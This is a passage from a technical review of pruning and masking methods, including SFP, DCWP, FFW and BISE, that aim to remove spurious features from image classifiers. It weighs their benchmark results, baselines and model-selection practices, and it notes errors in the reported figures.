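
| Offset from 2e | Pruning rate | OOD accuracy |
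|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27.9% | 73.0% |
| −0.5 | 45.1% | 79.8% |
| 0 | 56.7% | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | 62.1% | 84.2% |
| 1.0 | 74.4% | 76.2% |

The unmodified rule did best, which counts in its favour because it came from theory and not from tuning on the test distribution. But the results don't support 2e as an upper limit. Going 0.5 above it lost 2.1 points, while staying 0.5 below it, where Lemma 2 guarantees success, lost 6.5 points. This fits the table of pushes somewhat better than it fits the lemma, but five settings with no reported spread between training runs are weak evidence for either.

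The offsets are also very large compared with the values η normally takes. In the training step above, 2e was 0.19, so an offset of −0.5 would make η negative, which would reward large responses. The offsets may instead be fractions of 2e, in which case −1 turns the penalty off. On either reading, confidently classified images receive no penalty at the lowest setting, yet the pruning rate is still 27.9%. Some of the measured sparsity therefore probably comes from another source, such as ReLU units that would output zero anyway.

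Wang and colleagues don't define the pruning rate, which could refer to small gates, zero responses or deleted channels. They also don't name the dataset for this test, and 86.3% matches none of the SFP scores in their main results tables.

Raising η also increases overall sparsity, so the test can't separate the benefit of targeting from that of the right amount of sparsity. A control like Zhang and colleagues' random subnetworks would apply the same penalty to randomly chosen examples and adjust η until the pruning rate is again 56.7%. If accuracy stayed near 86%, the flagging would contribute little.

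### A similar penalty in a compression method

Penalising low-loss examples may help even without a spurious feature. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Manifold Regularized Dynamic Network Pruning*, used almost the same penalty as SFP to reduce the computation that image networks need. Their method, ManiDP, applies an L1 penalty to the channel gates only for images whose loss is at or below C, the mean loss of the previous epoch. The penalty's weight is proportional to (C − loss)/C, so it is strongest for the easiest images and falls smoothly to zero at the threshold, whereas SFP's penalty switches on abruptly.

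Tang and colleagues instead interpret a low loss as the sign of a simple image, such as a clear picture of a bird, which a smaller network can handle. They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with no planted cue. Pruning a 34-layer network raised its error by 1.43 points with a uniform penalty, but by 0.98 points with the penalty concentrated on easy images. Some of SFP's advantage over uniform sparsity could come from the same effect.

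They also describe a feedback loop that SFP shares. When the penalty makes an image harder to classify, the image's loss rises and the penalty on it weakens. SFP removes the penalty completely at the next step if the image's loss rises above the threshold. If sand is the network's main evidence for a camel, suppressing sand raises the loss, and the penalty may switch off before the network stops relying on sand.

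Unlike SFP, ManiDP actually switches channels off. It averages each channel's gate over many images and sets a threshold so that a chosen fraction of these averages, the pruning rate, falls below it. When classifying a new image, the network skips every channel whose gate for that image is below the threshold. With an additional term that gives similar images similar subnetworks, this cut the 34-layer network's computation by 55.3% and raised its error by 0.57 points.

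### Pruning or selective regularisation

*Dynamic Channel Selection in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes channel pruning as removing all the input and output connections of unimportant channels. By that standard, SFP as published is not pruning, because every channel remains in the network. Its objective is a form of selective activation regularisation, which penalises the network's responses to some examples but not others. The penalty can push channels' outputs close to zero, and the reported pruning rates suggest that this happens to many channels.

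SFP's gates also change from image to image. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes static importance, a channel's value over a whole dataset, from dynamic importance, which depends on the input. Zhang and colleagues' functional lottery ticket hypothesis concerns a fixed subnetwork and so needs a static mask. A network with input-dependent gates can't confirm it directly, however well the network performs.

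Unlike a deleted sand channel, a gated one can still influence a prediction if its gate opens. The module that computes the gates learns from the same biased data as the rest of the network, so it may also behave differently when the distribution changes.

SFP could be turned into a pruning method with only a few more steps. After training, one could average each gate over the training images, delete the channels with the lowest averages, fix the remaining gates at their average values and measure OOD accuracy without further training. If accuracy stayed about the same, SFP would have found a fixed subnetwork that generalises better. If it dropped sharply, SFP's improvement would depend on gates that adapt to each image, or on weak responses that the deletion removed.

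## What the SFP experiments show

Wang and colleagues first tested SFP on three synthetic datasets, and the 2024 version adds the seven datasets of DomainBed. SFP scores higher than ordinary training on nine of the ten. It is harder to tell how much of that lead comes from targeted pruning, because some baselines look weak and the main text doesn't explain how SFP's settings were chosen on DomainBed.

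### Results on the synthetic datasets

The table shows test accuracy in per cent on images with random colours or backgrounds. Each cell gives results for the full network, the MRM subnetwork and SFP, in that order. The last row shows results for a full network trained on unbiased data.

| Training loss | FullColoredMNIST | ColoredObject | SceneObject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 / 81.0 / 84.3 | 59.2 / 60.7 / 61.0 | 27.4 / 26.7 / 28.4 |
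| IRM | 78.0 / 89.3 / 89.9 | 62.9 / 64.5 / 65.8 | 36.9 / 36.9 / 38.1 |
| V-REx | 87.8 / 92.2 / 93.4 | 64.7 / 64.5 / 66.1 | 36.7 / 36.7 / 37.9 |
| Group DRO | 62.9 / 80.5 / 85.2 | 66.8 / 66.2 / 68.4 | 31.3 / 29.4 / 31.8 |
| ERM on unbiased data | 94.0 | 75.8 | 45.5 |

SFP has the highest score in all twelve comparisons, but its gain shrinks as the images become more natural. With ERM, it closes 69% of the gap to unbiased training on FullColoredMNIST, 11% on ColoredObject and 6% on SceneObject. On SceneObject, it raises the scores of the four full networks by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between runs, but Zhang and colleagues' ERM result on their version of SceneObject had a spread of ±2.7. Each SceneObject comparison is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because all four show a gain.

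The gain may shrink partly because both methods fit some training sets almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues (2023) report that ERM and SFP both classify at least 99.99% of the training images correctly on ColoredObject and SceneObject. At that point, the losses on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images are usually both close to zero, so they no longer separate the two groups. On FullColoredMNIST, ERM reaches only 94.0% training accuracy and SFP 97.5%, which leaves a larger loss gap for SFP to use.

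Changing the training loss often helps more than pruning does. On SceneObject, IRM alone gains 9.5 points over ERM, compared with 1.0 for SFP alone. On FullColoredMNIST, V-REx alone beats SFP alone by 3.5 points. These methods need an environment label for each image, whereas SFP needs only the overall share of bias-conflicting images. Where environment labels exist, the reason to use SFP is to improve the other methods further. Adding it to V-REx gains 5.6 points on coloured digits and 1.2 on real scenery.

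The best FullColoredMNIST score, 93.4% for SFP with V-REx, is 0.6 points below the unbiased reference, but that reference is low. Zhang and colleagues' unbiased network reached 99.0% on the same task, and the bias ratios used in the other experiments don't affect this comparison. Wang and colleagues' reference network reached only 93.4% on its own training data, so it was probably too small or stopped too early. If the other networks also stopped early, part of SFP's lead could come from learning faster, and longer training might reduce that lead.

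### How strong the baselines are

MRM's scores in the SFP experiments differ a lot from those in the original MRM paper. Both sets of experiments used the same bias ratios on ColoredObject and SceneObject. On ColoredObject, MRM gained 11.2 points in the original experiments but 1.5 in the SFP experiments. On SceneObject, it gained 2.1 points in the original experiments but lost 0.7 in the SFP experiments.

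MRM lowers accuracy in five of the twelve comparisons in the SFP table, but in none of the twelve that Zhang and colleagues published. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MRM is unstable. But MRM is sensitive to its sparsity setting, and they may have used an unsuitable one. Differences in the networks or in how the images were assembled could also be responsible, since even ERM (ordinary training) scores 10 points lower on SceneObject than in the original paper. SFP's 28.4% on SceneObject is below the 37.3% that Zhang and colleagues got with ERM.

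Wang and colleagues also compare SFP with SparseIRM, which learns a sparse mask together with IRM's objective. On FullColoredMNIST, they report that SFP's test accuracy is 3.41 points higher than SparseIRM's with a small fully connected network and 29.12 points higher with ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. The main text gives only these differences, but if SFP scored about 84% with ResNet-18, as it did in the main comparison, SparseIRM would have scored about 55%, below ERM's 62.2%. Poor tuning of SparseIRM for ResNet-18 could easily explain why the gap is so much larger with that network.

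Group DRO may also have had less information than it could use. Its FullColoredMNIST score is within a point of ERM's. DomainBed's version treats each domain as one group, and if the synthetic experiments did the same, both groups consisted mostly of bias-aligned images. Group DRO with a separate group for each combination of digit and colour would be a stronger baseline, although it needs many more labels.

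### What "without out-domain data" means

SFP's training sets contain many bias-conflicting images, although Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that SFP finds its subnetworks without "full exposure of out-domain data". These images make up 20% of one training environment and 40% of the other in FullColoredMNIST and ColoredObject, and 10% and 30% in SceneObject.

These images have random backgrounds, as the test images do, so the training set includes a sizeable sample drawn in the same way as the test data, alongside the biased images. If the two environments are equal in size and use all 60,000 MNIST training digits, about 18,000 digits have random colours. SFP doesn't need labels that mark these examples, which reduces labelling work, but nobody has shown that it works when the training set has no such examples.

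The theory assumes that bias-aligned examples greatly outnumber bias-conflicting ones, and a 70:30 mix barely meets that condition. Learning from Failure used data with as few as 0.5% bias-conflicting images, and Waterbirds has about 5%. With so few bias-conflicting images, the penalty could also shrink the invariant feature, as in the earlier two-channel example.

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice also do not need a group label for every training image, but the SFP experiments do not include either method. We therefore do not know whether suppressing responses to low-loss examples works better than giving high-loss examples more weight.

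### DomainBed results

Each DomainBed score is an average over the choices of test domain. ERM scores much higher on Colored MNIST here than the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, because colour still indicates the usual label in two of the three test domains. The third column gives the best score among the 12 other methods in Wang and colleagues' table.

| Dataset | ERM | Best other method | SFP | SFP minus ERM |
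|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8 | 68.8 | 71.6 | +13.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | +0.5 |
| VLCS | 77.2 | 77.9 | 79.2 | +2.0 |
| PACS | 83.0 | 83.7 | 90.7 | +7.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 | 68.2 | 71.8 | +5.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 | 54.4 | 57.8 | +4.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 41.8 | 40.0 | −1.3 |

On DomainNet, SFP does worse than ERM and four other methods in the same table. On Rotated MNIST, its gain is smaller than the margin of error of ±1.4. The other five gains are well above the published margins of error.

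SFP averages 72.8% over the seven datasets, 4.7 points above ERM. Taken at face value, this is an unusually large gain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods under equal conditions, none beat ERM's average by more than about one point.

It is also unclear how SFP's theory applies to some of these datasets. The domains of PACS are picture styles, and no group of its images is known to be bias-aligned. SFP's threshold depends on the proportions of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, but the main text doesn't give those proportions for any DomainBed dataset. If the gain on PACS is real, it may come from a general benefit of penalising easy images, like the one Tang and colleagues found on ImageNet, and have little to do with spurious features.

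### Settings chosen on the test domain

The baseline scores and their margins of error match those in *Fishr* (2021), by Rame, Dancette and Cord, for every dataset except VLCS and PACS. *Fishr* introduces a method of the same name that makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains. Wang and colleagues evidently reused its scores, which is common with a shared benchmark and fair if the new method follows the same procedure.

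The procedure in *Fishr* was test-domain selection, which DomainBed labels an oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow 20 tries per method under this rule and forbid stopping a run early because of its test-domain accuracy. Even so, they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, and they warn against comparing its results with results from other rules. In their original experiments, the choice of rule had a dramatic effect on Colored MNIST:

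| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points under the last rule and loses slightly to it under the first. None of the nine methods exceeded 52.0% when settings were chosen using the training domains. SFP's 71.6% therefore probably depends on test-domain selection too, and someone without labelled images from the new distribution might not be able to reproduce it.

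The main text of Wang and colleagues doesn't say how they chose SFP's settings. If they followed the procedure in *Fishr* with the same number of tries, the comparison is fair but applies to situations where some test data are available. If they tried more settings or picked the best moment to stop training, SFP's reported lead is too large. If they chose the settings without test-domain data, SFP was at a disadvantage and its reported lead is too small.

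The VLCS and PACS baselines come from a different source, because SFP uses ResNet-18 on those datasets and *Fishr* uses the larger ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues took their network choice from *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021), which rejects test-domain selection. They may also have taken the baseline scores from it, in which case the table mixes two selection rules. Their discussion of Office-Home certainly mixes them. It describes an improvement from 68.6% to 71.8%, but the 2021 paper reports 68.6% for models selected by leaving out each training domain in turn, while the other Office-Home baselines used test-domain selection.

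Model selection alone is unlikely to explain the PACS result. In the original DomainBed experiments, ERM's PACS score varied by 3.8 points between model-selection rules, about half of SFP's 7.7-point gain. Wang and colleagues also say they used DomainBed's default settings for PACS and VLCS, which leaves less room for tuning. But SFP's 90.7% with ResNet-18 is 3.5 points above the best ResNet-50 score in *Fishr*. A smaller network rarely beats all the larger ones by that much, so PACS is the first result a replication should check.

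### Errors and missing results

Three of the printed DomainBed averages are wrong. The seven ERM scores average 68.1%, but the table gives 70.6%. IRM's average should be 66.4% instead of 69.0%, and the average for Mixup, which trains on blends of images, should be 68.5% instead of 63.3%. Because of the ERM error, Wang and colleagues claim that SFP leads ERM by 2.2 points, when their own scores give a lead of 4.7. This understates SFP's lead, so the error looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to make the method look better.

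Some of the gains quoted in the text, however, come from comparisons that favour SFP. The "up to 14.0%" improvement on the digit datasets is measured against the weakest method on Colored MNIST. SFP's lead over the strongest competing method, Fishr, is 2.8 points. The table also omits five methods from the comparison in the *Fishr* paper, including CORAL, which had the second-highest average in that comparison, and Fish, which scored 43.4% on DomainNet.

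The abstracts of both preprints report improvements of up to 4.72 points over structure-based methods and 23.35 points over other methods. The first figure is SFP's lead over MRM when both use group DRO on FullColoredMNIST. SFP's lead over group DRO alone in the same experiment is 85.24 − 62.89 = 22.35 points, the largest such difference in Wang and colleagues' results, so 23.35 is probably a typo. The 2024 abstract gives no figure.

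SFP scores 84.3% on FullColoredMNIST in the main comparison and 86.3% in the test of the penalty strength η, which may have used the same dataset. The synthetic scores in the 2024 paper are the 2022 scores rounded, although the objective changed between the two papers from penalising the last feature maps to penalising every layer. The η test is new in 2024, so its higher score may come from the new objective. If the two-point difference is instead ordinary variation between runs, that variation is larger than SFP's lead over MRM in eight of the twelve synthetic comparisons.

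Wang and colleagues also list CelebA and Waterbirds among their datasets but report no results for either. This is the most damaging omission, because these are the standard tests for spurious features in photographs, and the results would have let readers compare SFP's worst-group accuracy with that of Just Train Twice, SPARE and group DRO.

### Replication

All the SFP scores above come from Wang and colleagues. A search of preprints for SFP by name found only their own two papers, but it would miss later papers that use SFP as a baseline without naming it in the title or abstract. The 2024 paper links to a GitHub repository for its appendix but doesn't say whether the repository contains the code.

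A replication could start with FullColoredMNIST, which would need little compute. Running SFP with Zhang and colleagues' original bias ratios of 1.0 and 0.9 would cut the bias-conflicting share from about 30% to about 5%, which is closer to what the theory assumes. It would also allow a direct comparison with the 73.0% they published for MRM.

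## Learning a mask from bias labels or from minority examples

SFP penalises responses to low-loss examples and relies on training to find better features. A more direct approach is to freeze a trained network and search for the mask that makes it most accurate when the spurious feature does not help. MRM runs this kind of search on the unmodified biased data, where the spurious feature is useful, so its objective does little to favour removing that feature. Later methods encourage its removal by giving extra weight to bias-conflicting examples or by using labels for the spurious feature.

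### Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, propose a search that needs no labels for the spurious feature. Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP) takes a biased training set with ordinary class labels and works in four steps:

1. Train a deliberately biased network with generalised cross-entropy, as Learning from Failure does. Treat the training examples it misclassifies as bias-conflicting (set C) and all others as bias-aligned (set A).
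2. Train the main network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
3. Learn one logit per weight with the Gumbel-sigmoid trick, and remove the weights whose logits end up at or below zero.
4. Fine-tune the surviving weights from their trained values, without resetting them.

The output is a sparse network with adjusted weights. The cost is two full training runs, plus the mask search and the fine-tuning.

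The mask search minimises

L = λ_up·CE(C) + CE(A) + λ_align·L_align + λ₁·Σ|θ|

where CE(C) and CE(A) are the average cross-entropies over the two sets, θ stands for the logits, and the λs are settings. Because each set has its own average, the two count equally even when λ_up is 1. If C holds 1% of the data, each example in it then has 99 times the weight of an example in A, and a larger λ_up increases this further.

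The last term in DCWP's objective is meant to make the mask sparse. As printed, it pulls every logit towards zero, and a weight with a logit of zero is on half the time. MRM's penalty also lowers positive logits, but it keeps lowering them once they turn negative, whereas DCWP's pushes them back up.

L_align is a contrastive loss, which compares the network's final features for pairs of images. It draws each bias-conflicting example towards all examples of its class, and each bias-aligned example towards only the bias-conflicting examples of its class. Suppose 2s are usually green and 7s usually red, and the features are one number for shape and one for colour, scaled to length 1. A red 2 shares its shape with a green 2 and its colour with a red 7, so it is equally similar to both. If those are the only other images and the temperature is 1, its contrastive loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Removing the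 colour feature makes the two 2s identical and the 7 their opposite, which lowers the loss to 0.13. L_align therefore pushes the search to remove colour weights, which the cross-entropy alone might not do.

The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images for ERM, MRM and DCWP, in that order. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the spurious cue is the type of corruption, such as fog.

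| Bias-conflicting share of training data | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62.4 / 61.0 / 93.4 | 22.0 / 23.9 / 35.9 |
| 1% | 81.7 / 80.4 / 96.0 | 28.0 / 27.8 / 41.6 |
| 2% | 89.3 / 89.3 / 97.2 | 34.6 / 33.5 / 49.0 |
| 5% | 95.2 / 95.2 / 98.0 | 45.7 / 47.0 / 56.2 |

MRM stays within 2 points of ERM in every row, far short of the 15-point gain Zhang and colleagues reported on FullColoredMNIST, where about 4.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting. At a similar share, Park and colleagues' ERM network already scored 95.2%, which left little room for improvement. But MRM also didn't help at 0.5%, where there was much more room.

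DCWP still works with a fairly poor set C. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, the biased network's errors included 75% of those images, and 86% of the errors were bias-conflicting. When an ordinary network stopped early was used instead, only 20% of the errors were bias-conflicting, and DCWP's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above the 34.6% of the best competing method. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, the errors included only 31% of the bias-conflicting faces, but DCWP's accuracy on such faces was 60.4%, compared with 52.3% for ERM. However, Park and colleagues chose the BFFHQ model by its accuracy on unbiased images, so that result used some information from outside the biased training set.

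### Debiasing surgeon

Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, ask whether an ordinarily trained network already contains an unbiased subnetwork that works without fine-tuning. Their method, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. It requires much more information about the bias than DCWP does, because it uses a balanced dataset, in which the cue is unrelated to the class, with a label for the cue on every example. For digits on coloured backgrounds, they generated 60,000 balanced images and used 36,000 of them to learn the mask.

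FFW attaches a second classifier, the bias head, to the network's final features and trains it to predict the cue. Each weight w gets a parameter m. If m is positive, the weight keeps its value. If m is negative, the weight becomes 2w·sigmoid(m/τ), where τ is a temperature. With m = −1, the weight keeps 54% of its value at τ = 1 and 4% at τ = 0.25, so lowering the temperature turns gradual shrinking into removal. A structured version does the same to whole neurons. The search adjusts the m's to minimise

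J = CE + γ·I(b, b̂)

where I is the mutual information between the true cue b and the bias head's prediction b̂, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the cue. Each time validation performance levels off, FFW halves τ, and it stops when the soft mask performs as well as a hard one.

Mutual information is zero only when the bias head's prediction carries no information about the cue. Making the head wrong would not be enough, because with two colours, the colour can still be inferred from a prediction that is always wrong.

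When 1% of the digits in the original training data were bias-conflicting, FFW raised unbiased accuracy from 88.5% to 97.8% by removing 46.5% of the weights. The bias head's accuracy on colour fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, where chance is 10%. When weights were removed by size instead, the head still identified colour 98.3% of the time, even with 90% of the weights gone. On CelebA, FFW raised accuracy from 80.4% to 87.1%.

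Searching for a subnetwork with 36,000 balanced images makes little sense as a way to get an accurate digit classifier, because anyone with those images could train on them directly. The search is useful as evidence about what a biased network contains. Zhang and colleagues' mask experiments left open whether the search found a digit recogniser or assembled one from arbitrary weights. Nahon and colleagues ran their search on networks at different stages of training. During the first epoch, the networks had learned only colour, and the search found no useful subnetwork. After 10 epochs, the subnetwork scored 46.4%, compared with 16.7% for the full network. The same balanced images were available each time, so the difference must come from what the network had learned. However, FFW also penalises information about colour, which makes its search harder than a search for accuracy alone, so the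 comparison doesn't show whether Zhang and colleagues' masks found a digit recogniser or assembled one.

The evidence is less clear on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where FFW raised accuracy from 20.5% to 51.6% with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, although it removed only 7% of the network. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the mask may have recovered features learned there rather than from the biased data.

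FFW did poorly in two settings. When only 0.1% of the digits were bias-conflicting, the subnetwork scored 22.3% and the original network 10.0%, presumably because the original network had learned little about shape. On Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right halves of the background are separate cues, FFW lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 36.4%. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 7.7% to 34.6%, but only because the network became almost equally inaccurate on every group.

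### BISE

FFW's objective fails when its data are biased. If 99% of the digits have their usual colour, a bias head that uses only shape can predict the colour 99% of the time, so a penalty on colour information also penalises shape. *Bias In, Bias Out?*, which shares some authors with the FFW paper, reports that with a biased training set, FFW's subnetwork scored 80.6%, below the full network's 88.9%.

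Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), the method which that paper introduces, makes two changes. It computes the mutual information only on bias-conflicting examples, where shape reveals little about colour, and it reweights the task loss so that the training set counts as if it were balanced. The objective is

J = CE_reweighted + γ·I(b̂, b)

with γ = 1. For C classes and a bias-aligned share ρ, a bias-aligned example gets the weight 1/(Cρ) and a bias-conflicting one (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). With ten digits and ρ = 0.99, these weights are 0.10 and 90, so a single bias-conflicting digit counts as much as 891 bias-aligned ones.

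BISE takes a trained network and its biased training set, with a label for the cue on every example. Its steps are close to FFW's. It trains a bias head, then alternates between updating the mask and updating the head while the temperature falls. BISE switches off whole neurons or filters, so the pruned network runs faster on ordinary hardware. On CelebA, it cut the computation per image by 55%.

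| Dataset | Original network | BISE mask | Mask and fine-tuning | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 1% bias-conflicting | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 21% |
| Biased MNIST, 0.1% bias-conflicting | 10.0 | 15.7 | 60.5 | 86% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% bias-conflicting | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 82% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% bias-conflicting | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 78% |
| CelebA | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 68% |
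| Multi-Color MNIST | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 17% |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 26% |

The scores are accuracies on unbiased test data, except on CivilComments. The task there is to recognise toxic online comments, and the cue is any mention of a sensitive attribute such as religion. The last column gives the share of parameters removed or, for CivilComments, the share of neurons removed from the layers that BISE may prune.

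BISE learns its mask without unbiased data, but where an unbiased validation set exists, the table reports scores for the mask that did best on it. On CivilComments, using the final mask instead lowers worst-group accuracy from 80.4% to 67.9%, so more than half of the 21-point gain depends on data that the method is not supposed to need. The choice hardly matters elsewhere. The final mask scores 95.7% on Biased MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting digits and 90.1% on CelebA.

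BISE avoids retraining the network but still takes a lot of computation. The mask for a CelebA network with 11 million weights has only 3,840 parameters, but every update requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network. With the default settings, the temperature halves every 10 epochs until it is below 0.001, which takes 100 epochs, and the bias head gets 50 more epochs after each temperature step. By comparison, the original CelebA network trained for 50 epochs in total. The defaults are probably wasteful, because accuracy on Biased MNIST was 95.9% with one epoch per temperature step, and also 95.9% with one epoch of extra training for the head.

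Cue labels may also be unnecessary. In one experiment, *Bias In, Bias Out?* replaces them with the predictions of a network trained for a single epoch, assuming that such a network has learned mostly the cue. Accuracy on CelebA was 87.5% with these predictions and 89.7% with cue labels. The 87.5% is somewhat optimistic because it averages the three best seeds (training runs with different random starting points).

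### The methods side by side

The table compares what the three mask methods require and how they perform on CelebA. It also includes last-layer retraining, which keeps every feature and fits a new final layer on balanced data. Its scores come from Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*.

| Method | Needed information about the bias | Removed | Weights trained after masking | CelebA accuracy, before → after |
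|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP | None per example | Single weights | All survivors | 47.0 → 79.3 (worst group) |
| FFW | Cue labels on balanced data | Single weights or neurons | None | 80.4 → 87.1 (unbiased average) |
| BISE | Cue labels on the training data | Neurons or filters | None, or all survivors | 76.5 → 89.7 (unbiased average) |
| BISE with predicted labels | None per example | Neurons or filters | None | 76.5 → 87.5 (unbiased average) |
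| Last-layer retraining | Group labels on a smaller balanced set | Nothing | No mask; new final layer | 43.9 → 80.6 (worst group) |

A method's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-group accuracy, so the two can't be ranked against each other. For example, four equally sized groups with accuracies of 95%, 95%, 95% and 65% average 87.5%. We therefore can't tell from the published CelebA scores whether FFW and BISE are better or worse than DCWP on the worst-performing group of faces.

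### Whether the mask or the rebalanced data does the work

All these methods both remove part of the network and change how much the bias-conflicting examples count. Park and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two changes on coloured digits, where 1% of the images were bias-conflicting.

| Pruning | Rebalanced loss | Contrastive term | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 43.1% |
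| Yes | For the mask only | No | 50.3% |
| No | Yes | No | 73.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, during fine-tuning and masking | 88.0% |

A further run with pruning and rebalancing but no contrastive term scored 84.8%. Without pruning, rebalancing and the contrastive term raise accuracy on digits by 36 points, and pruning then adds another 9. On CelebA, the same two changes raise worst-group accuracy from 47.0% to 67.9%, and pruning raises it to 79.3%. Rebalancing and the contrastive term therefore account for about four fifths of the total gain on digits and two thirds on CelebA. These proportions may not carry over to a well-tuned network, because Park and colleagues chose the optimiser for the digit runs to lower the baseline, which is 43.1% here and 81.7% in their main results.

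Pruning's share of the gain is still too large to dismiss, but it may not come from removing colour. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network can fit its rare examples without learning to generalise from them, and oversampling a few images encourages this kind of memorising. Park and colleagues argue that a mask makes memorising harder because the search draws a new random subnetwork at every step. If this explains the gain, a random mask with the same number of weights might also help, but Park and colleagues didn't include one in their ablation.

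The BISE ablation keeps the network's weights frozen, so rebalancing can affect only the choice of filters. The original network scores 88.9% on Biased MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting digits.

| Rebalanced loss | Penalty on colour information | Accuracy | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 96.0% | 19% |
| No | Yes | 91.1% | 19% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1% | 21% |

The penalty on colour information makes the network smaller but changes accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction, so it doesn't explain the improvement in digit recognition. This weakens the case for targeted pruning, because the penalty is the only part of BISE that directly targets the spurious feature. The labels that identify bias-conflicting examples are still useful, since the rebalanced loss depends on them.

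Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a mask can improve accuracy once the data are rebalanced, since accuracy rose by 7 points without any change to the weights. In the same setting, removing filters by the size of their weights did not improve on the original network at any sparsity, and random removal was worse still. The results don't include the unpruned network fine-tuned with the same rebalanced loss. That comparison matters most with 0.1% bias-conflicting digits, where accuracy is 15.7% with the mask alone and 60.5% after fine-tuning, because the full network might have gained as much from fine-tuning.

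In earlier published results on CivilComments, training all the weights with rebalanced groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, between the 67.9% of BISE's final mask and the 80.4% of its best one. This comparison is rough because the results come from different code and training runs. It shows only that the mask has no obvious advantage when it isn't selected on unbiased data.

### Retraining the last layer

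Unlike pruning, last-layer retraining keeps all of a network's features and changes only the weight each one gets in the decision. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as deep feature reweighting (DFR). The method trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and fits a new final layer on data with groups of equal size.

In the two-feature example from the start, retraining on data where colour agrees with the label half the time would set the weight on colour to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and leave the weight on shape at 1.73, which is the same classifier that pruning produced. Retraining can also separate mixed features. Suppose one neuron outputs shape + colour and another outputs colour alone. The original classifier is then 1.73 times the first neuron plus 0.47 times the second. Removing the second neuron leaves a classifier that outputs zero when shape and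 colour disagree, and removing the first leaves only colour. Retraining gives the neurons weights of 1.73 and −1.73, so colour cancels and shape remains. A mask over the two neurons can't do this because it can't change a weight's sign.

In other cases, masks have an advantage over a new final layer because they can act inside the network, before the features mix, while a new final layer can use only what reaches it.

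In Deng and colleagues' tests, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.9% to 80.6% with an 18-layer network, close to DCWP's 79.3%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 91.3% with a 50-layer network, compared with 88.8% for group DRO. The method used to train the features made little difference on CelebA: when they retrained the final layers of networks trained by six methods, including ERM, on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was always between about 79% and 84%.

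This is separate evidence for FFW's main finding that ordinary training on biased data can produce a network that learns the invariant feature well but doesn't rely on it. It also weakens the case for pruning, because if a new final layer is enough, good worst-group accuracy on these datasets doesn't require removing the spurious feature. DCWP has one clear advantage, which is that it needs no group labels, whereas last-layer retraining needs them for its balanced set.

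### Whether the cue can come back

Removing a feature might still affect any further training of the network. Nahon and colleagues say they have validated that the pruned architecture is incapable of learning the bias.

Their evidence is that the bias head barely does better than chance on several datasets. This shows that a simple classifier can't read colour from the final features while the surviving weights keep their values. A claim about the architecture would also have to hold when those weights change, but they never retrain the pruned network on biased data. The claim seems unlikely to hold in general, because a network with half its weights left still receives every colour channel, and a few connections are enough to detect a background colour.

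The ablation of DCWP includes something close to the missing experiment. In one row, the search found the mask using rebalanced data, and ordinary training on the biased data then adjusted the surviving weights. Accuracy was 50.3%, only 7 points above the unpruned network, while continued rebalancing kept it above 84%. The mask offered some protection, but the network mostly went back to using colour. FFW's masks might protect better because they come from balanced data and an explicit penalty on colour.

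Deng and colleagues ran a related test on unpruned networks. They took networks trained on CelebA by various methods, froze the features and trained a new final layer on the original biased data.

| Training method | Original final layer | New final layer, biased data | Gender readable from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 93.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
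| Group DRO with BFR | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

The middle columns give worst-group accuracy, and the last column gives the accuracy of a separate linear classifier that predicts gender. Group DRO loses almost all of its robustness with the new layer. When Deng and colleagues instead continued ordinary training of the whole network for 30 epochs, its worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6%.

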